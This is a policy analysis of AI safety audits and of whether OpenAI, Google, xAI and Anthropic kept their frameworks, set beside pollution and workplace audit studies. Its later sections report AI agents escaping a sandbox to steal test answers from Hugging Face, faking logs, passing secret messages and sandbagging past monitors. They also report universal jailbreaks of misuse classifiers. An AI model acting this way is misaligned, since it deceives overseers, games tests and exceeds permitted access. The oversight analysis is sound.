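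Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. The auditor measures the pollutants in a plant's chimney gases and wastewater and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator, which can close the plant or cut off its electricity. The plant normally hires the auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe their experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. At 240 of them, the old system continued. At the other 233, which they chose at random, they made four changes:

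- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold the money or offer more.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one. So the main problem was how auditors were hired and paid, rather than a few dishonest auditors.

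Plants with the new audits also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The auditors could not force plants to install filters, so the plants presumably cut pollution because the regulator would now learn about it.

The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also depended on a regulator that would act on bad results. In a second experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists and the regulator doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly, because the extra random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than officials found when they picked the plants themselves.

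### Inspections and monitors

Government inspections did more good in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with a similar workplace that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

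This is much better evidence than that from most studies of compliance programs, because inspections were assigned at random and the outcome measured was injuries rather than documents. But the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards, such as a machine without a guard, which are much easier to spot than a dangerous ability in an AI model.

Inspections may also make companies more likely to keep their own promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record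 or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

These are correlations, and regulators don't choose at random whom to monitor. Still, the results raise doubts about SB 53, which requires companies to adopt frameworks under threat of a fine but doesn't provide for routine inspections. The developers that most need a framework may also be the least likely to follow it.

When a company settles a criminal case, prosecutors sometimes require it to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider, often a lawyer, who reviews its compliance for a few years and reports to the government. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, 2023) compared companies that had monitors with companies that settled without one. Companies had about a fifth fewer violations while a monitor was there, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

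Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies with weak compliance, which could bias the comparison in either direction. But if the result is right, companies changed their behavior only while they were monitored. That is a reason to prefer permanent checks to a single thorough review.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The requirement to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report might not appear until 2029.

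The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the results. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell advice to the developer. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though nobody has yet settled what those are for AI safety.

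Even with a ban on paying auditors based on their results, auditors still hope to be hired again, and there are very few large frontier developers. Suppose a firm audits three of them for $5 million each. If it loses one client over a harsh report, it loses a third of that revenue. A developer can therefore put pressure on an auditor without mentioning the result.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the full versions of documents the developer redacted before publishing. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for model weights, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

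The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. The act doesn't define this term. A developer that ran 48 of the 50 tests in its framework might count as substantially compliant even if the missing two were for biological weapons. But the auditor must also describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, so readers could still learn about the missing tests. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls".

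Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer redacts the report itself, on the same grounds as in California. DLA Piper finds that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. But the act exempts full reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests, so legislators may have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

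Illinois can fine a developer for failing to get an audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so if an audit cost $5 million, skipping it would be cheaper, at least until the state brought several cases or customers noticed. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk could make the audits effective, but it also gives developers a motive to choose a lenient auditor and redact heavily.

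Illinois has adopted few of the features that made the Gujarat audits more honest:

| Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses | Auditors compete to please developers |
| A central fund paid a fixed fee | The developer pays, but not according to the result | The auditor can still lose the next contract |
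| Engineers repeated some measurements | No repeat checks | A careless or dishonest audit may go unnoticed |
| Auditors earned more for accurate readings | No reward for accuracy | Auditors gain little from extra effort |
| The regulator received the readings | The state receives a redacted report | Officials may miss the most important evidence |

In principle, Illinois could copy the first three. Developers could pay into a common fund, the state could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be hard at first because few organisations are qualified, and some of those may already advise the developers. The accuracy bonus would be harder still, because it requires a correct answer to check the auditor's against. An auditor's count of skipped tests can be checked this way, but there may never be a correct answer for whether a model's risk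 is low.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of outside checking at a company's invitation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

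METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and the private version of the August risk report. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's records, whereas the engineers in Gujarat repeated measurements themselves.

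The private report showed METR how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated research, which readers could not tell from the public version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have told them more than calling it less than two. In Anthropic's defence, the private report said the company's estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of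 possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. He accepts the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it trains models faster would be valuable to competitors, but the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence about accelerating research. Readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust, because METR's agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

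Other agreements between METR and Anthropic gave METR less freedom. Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR published it in September. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions to that review, and METR's conclusions did not change. But a company that sets the terms of a review can make them more restrictive when it expects a worse result.

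METR is less dependent on Anthropic than a paid auditor would be. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so it can risk annoying a developer. But it can't easily replace the access a developer gives it, and the developer may decline to offer that again. METR acknowledged after its first review of this kind, in 2025, that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

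### Licensing the verifiers

Several proposals would let governments decide who is qualified to audit AI developers. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire as auditors. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a more ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them.

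A licence would give an auditor something to lose besides its client. Suppose a false clean report protects a $5 million yearly contract for three more years, but carries a 20% chance of losing a licence worth $100 million. The expected loss of $20 million exceeds the $15 million protected, so the auditor does better to report honestly. If the chance of being caught is only 5%, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the false report becomes profitable. Licensing therefore works only if somebody checks the auditors' work often enough, as the engineers did in Gujarat, because catastrophes are too rare to reveal which auditors are poor.

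Competition could make matters worse if developers still chose their own verifier, since the easiest way to win clients may be to ask less of them. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government withdraw the licence of a private regulator that fails to deliver the required outcomes, but the same shortage of measurable outcomes makes such failure hard to establish.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal standard only if that standard has equivalent audit requirements. A weaker federal standard therefore could not replace the Illinois audits, though a federal law that overrides the act entirely still could end them.

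Whoever licenses the auditors will need to define a good audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, works on this question and does not sell audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time and accept some of the company's claims without checking them. Auditors at the highest level verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

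Such a scale would help readers because "independently audited" could describe anything from a week spent reading documents to a year with full access to the training data. METR's comment about gaming suggests that even a well-resourced evaluator with unusual access is far from the top level.

### Can an audit fix a weak framework?

An audit of a weak framework may do more harm than no audit. Suppose a developer promises only that senior staff will meet and consider the evidence before each release. The auditor reads the minutes, confirms that the staff met and reports substantial compliance. Customers and judges may then take the report as proof that the model is safe, much as Edelman found that judges took grievance procedures as proof of fair treatment. Since most frameworks are vague, this could happen often.

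Auditors who judge whether a framework and its evidence are good enough can find problems that a check for published documents would miss. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also had not properly considered that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully.

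Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, against the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. The testers didn't need an agreed standard of adequacy to find them, because a missed attack is clearly a failure.

Under the Illinois act, an auditor could refuse to pass a framework that has no thresholds. The detailed assessment of internal controls could also reveal that a safety officer has no power to stop a release. But the act calls for recommendations on how to comply better, not on whether the thresholds are too high or the safeguards too weak. An auditor could comment on these things anyway, but a developer that disliked the comments could hire a different auditor the following year.

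Judgements of adequacy are also easier to distort than counts of completed tests. Gujarat's auditors misreported a number that anyone with the right instrument could measure again. The nearest equivalent check on a judgement is to give a second team the same evidence and publish both opinions, but a disagreement wouldn't show that either team was dishonest. According to Brinsa, for example, METR staff working on the same assessment of Anthropic were not unanimous about how fast the company was improving its models.

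## Whether AI companies followed their frameworks

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, most public evidence on whether developers keep their promises comes from the developers' own reports and from outsiders who compare those reports with the frameworks. The Midas Project has made most of the accusations that developers broke their promises. It campaigns on AI safety, so its claims need checking against what the companies wrote.

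Companies had a mixed record on earlier voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant that a company had published nothing that earned a point, so it may still have protected its weights.

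### The safeguard OpenAI left out for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a model at this level in cybersecurity might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

For such a model, the framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse by customers. If OpenAI uses the model widely in-house, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives staff or sabotages their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by omitting the misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

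OpenAI denied this. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework's text favours the critics' reading. Its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment, without any condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the next column of the table, which explains why the capability is dangerous, so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard need only address the danger described beside it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. This agrees with the critics, but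 "probably" suggests that the wording was not perfectly clear.

OpenAI could also have complied by writing a formal report arguing that the model lacked the autonomous capability to cause severe harm, even if misaligned. The framework lists this among the arguments the company may use, but OpenAI would have needed good evidence for it. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for such a report, because the monitoring did not work in real time and so could not prevent harm.

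The outside evidence on autonomy is mixed. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that the model kept losing track of its reasoning between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

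OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that the model was High. It also could not measure the model's autonomy well, but it assumed that the model fell below the autonomy threshold and so did not have to apply a safeguard.

Whether OpenAI broke the law also depends on which document was its legal framework in February. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding. SB 53 had required a framework since 1 January, but OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May. So if the Preparedness Framework was not binding in February, OpenAI needed another document that was. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

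The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI's February defence does not obviously cover them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

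### Did the safeguards against misuse work?

OpenAI did apply the safeguards against misuse that a High rating requires. An automated monitor checks requests and answers, and it blocks the most dangerous ones. OpenAI can also ban accounts, and it requires people who often use risky functions to verify their identity.

The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. It succeeded on 78% of requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI had also organised two exercises against the monitor. In one, testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. In the other, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked.

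OpenAI accepted the remaining risk, partly because it expected to catch people who got past the monitor. Repeated attempts make an attacker easier to notice. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 200 attempts would raise at least one about 87% of the time. But OpenAI relies partly on the same monitor to decide which accounts to investigate, so a jailbreak that gets past it might raise no alarm.

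OpenAI could therefore truthfully report that it had the promised safeguards, even though a skilled team could get past an important part of them in a day or two.

### Missing risk ratings for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three risk tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times by not publishing the tiers for its preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers.

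OpenAI again answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework instead.

In its legal framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", documenting the results of its risk assessments in a report, and publishing "details" in system cards or elsewhere. This does not clearly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

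The missing tier label hardly matters for cyberattacks, because readers can work out the tier by comparing definitions. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical is almost word for word the same as that of Tier 3 in the legal document.

The accusation is stronger for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The framework covers self-improvement, but that is only part of the danger. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including those for the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

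OpenAI published much of the evidence on whether Astra reached Tier 2 for loss of control, but not its own conclusion. Under the legal framework, a model reaches that tier if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. A published conclusion would have shown whether OpenAI counts evasion that sometimes succeeds as reliable, and the attorney general could have held the company to it.

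### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

Google promised in its framework to re-evaluate a model after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

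When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

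Her comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because Deep Think uses more computing time per question than the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer baseline. Still, a jump this large is hard to call immaterial. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since the passage Gallagher quotes does not mention publication. But SB 53 separately requires a public report for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Google would have a weak case if the update was either, and only Google knows exactly which model it was running.

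xAI's case is simpler because its promise contained a number, the MASK limit that it dropped in June 2026. By Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after setting that limit in August 2025. The model scored 71.9% for dishonesty, well above the permitted 50%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

This argument has some merit, since people ask a coding model fewer questions about the world. But programmers also let such a model act on their behalf, and Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous when it does. xAI could have written an exemption into the framework, which it had published only a week earlier. This looks like the clearest breach of the four, but it happened before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have fined the company for it.

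xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction. The result might reflect a more honest model, good luck or training aimed at the test.

### Claude Opus 4 and protections against biological weapons

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is probably the best example of a framework changing a company's conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the protections, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

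Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers as Claude writes them. It also tightened security around the model weights, for example by requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

No state law required any of this, and the EU's rules for such models had not yet taken effect. Anthropic's commercial interests mostly weighed against the protections, because classifiers use computing time and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic may have wanted them anyway, to avoid the scandal of a customer using Claude to build a weapon. But its engineers knew from the policy years in advance that they would need the protections, which gave them a reason to start work before any model was dangerous.

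Anthropic's framework apparently changed the company's conduct, but the company also made the framework easier to meet. About a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard so that its protections no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it.

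*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimates that outside testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers, on an older Claude model, without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened a more usable version to public testing, a participant found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but these tests don't show how many real attempts the classifiers have stopped.

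### Why OpenAI paused some work on Astra

OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

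This was not a complete halt, since work that met the requirements could continue. The promise may not have required one, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, not until it has proved that they work. OpenAI could specify new requirements, declare them sufficient and continue. The company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not finished when Astra reached that level.

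On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its automated monitoring, which added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

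OpenAI spent more than it would have needed to if it were concerned only with appearances. But the new safeguards did not delay Astra for long, since OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the incident has a large role in the company's own chronology. Immediately after it, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

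OpenAI apparently expanded one safeguard because of its framework, not just because of the incident. After the incident, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical under the framework, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by staff.

Critics think OpenAI should have acted sooner. In July, three of them told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion seemed to have already reached the Critical level. One of the three, Johnston, acknowledged that the level's wording left room for dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not directly say at the time whether the models had reached Critical. In August it said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the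 two models, was only High, but it did not rate the unreleased one. If the critics are right about the unreleased model, the duty to halt had applied for weeks before OpenAI acted on it.

### The September pause as a test

OpenAI paused again in September after its own controls failed. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training exercise was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that decides which internet addresses a program can look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until 1 October.

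OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe under stated conditions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the agent got out, one of the written assumptions was plainly false, so staff did not have to debate whether the model had reached a new level of danger.

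This is good evidence that a document can affect decisions, but the document was neither the legal framework nor a capability threshold. SB 53 does not require a company to stop training when a control fails. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to review safeguards that were not working as expected and to have adequate ones in place while it developed a Critical model. Those requirements could imply a pause, but they did not expressly require one for a broken filter.

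OpenAI was also under public pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The broken safety case explains why OpenAI stopped the affected run, but it explains less well why the company stopped everything else several days later. OpenAI might have been responding to what it had learned about the gap, to the bad publicity or to both.

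In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training no longer had live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI still writes and judges its own safety cases, so it could choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail visibly.

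Assumptions about monitoring will be particularly hard to check. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a future model escapes and hides it, nobody will know that the safety case was wrong or that they need to pause.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson was better placed than any outside watchdog to know how the reports affected decisions, but his criticism is too general to show that OpenAI broke a promise. OpenAI's reply does not refute him, because a company can stop after a serious failure and still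 have a culture that makes such failures likely.

### Law, policy, incident or self-interest?

None of these changes has a single proven cause. The table gives rough judgements of how much each possible cause probably contributed.

| Change | Law | Company's own policy | Incident | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 protections, May 2025 | Very little | Strong | None known | Mostly against |
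| OpenAI's tighter research security, July 2026 | Unclear | Some | Strong | Mixed |
| Extra controls on Astra, August 2026 | Unclear | Strong | Some | Mixed |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unclear | Some, through the safety case | Strong | Mixed |

SB 53 alone does not seem to explain OpenAI's August slowdown, since Anthropic was also subject to the act and did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. OpenAI had recently suffered a serious incident and still had a promise to halt, while Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause in February. Anthropic's safeguards may also have been better, which would have given it less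 reason to stop.

The law could still have mattered indirectly. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. OpenAI did not cite this as a reason, and the timing may be a coincidence. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also makes it riskier for a company to keep quiet about a model it suspects is Critical.

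Commercial interest is difficult to separate from concern for safety. OpenAI lost time and computing power by pausing, but it could have lost customers if there had been another escape. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might prefer a company that looked in control. A Critical rating also has some value as advertising, since it implies that the model is extremely capable.

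Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI had already started building this monitoring when it made the request. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the original bill. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he also thought the rules might be necessary.

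## Incident reports, investigations and fines

SB 53 depends on developers to notice their own accidents and report the most serious ones to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did. A state official later said that the law had not required OpenAI to report it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

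OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and was relying on an isolated environment to contain them, but they got out. By OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, partly by using stolen login details, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

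About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or software.

OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

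### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
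- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. In California, the developer must normally report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also use the state's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a victim like Hugging Face can file a report itself.

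On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The first three kinds did not apply because the attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

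### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

The fourth kind requires no injury, so the answer depends on whether there was deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the conditions for this kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, and find the answer far from clear.

The models had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. This might count as deceiving the company, or the models might just have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about faked logs makes deception much more likely. Snow gave his opinion before that finding came out.

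The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. It would apply if OpenAI had asked a model to fool its monitors, to see whether it could. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had asked the models to hack in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

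They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the damage was small and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk of catastrophe a little. There is also a reasonable case that the incident met the condition. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack by a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and the models carried out such an attack on a far smaller scale. OpenAI also took days to realise that it was responsible, so it might not have stopped a worse attack in time. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but it looks weaker now than it did on 10 August.

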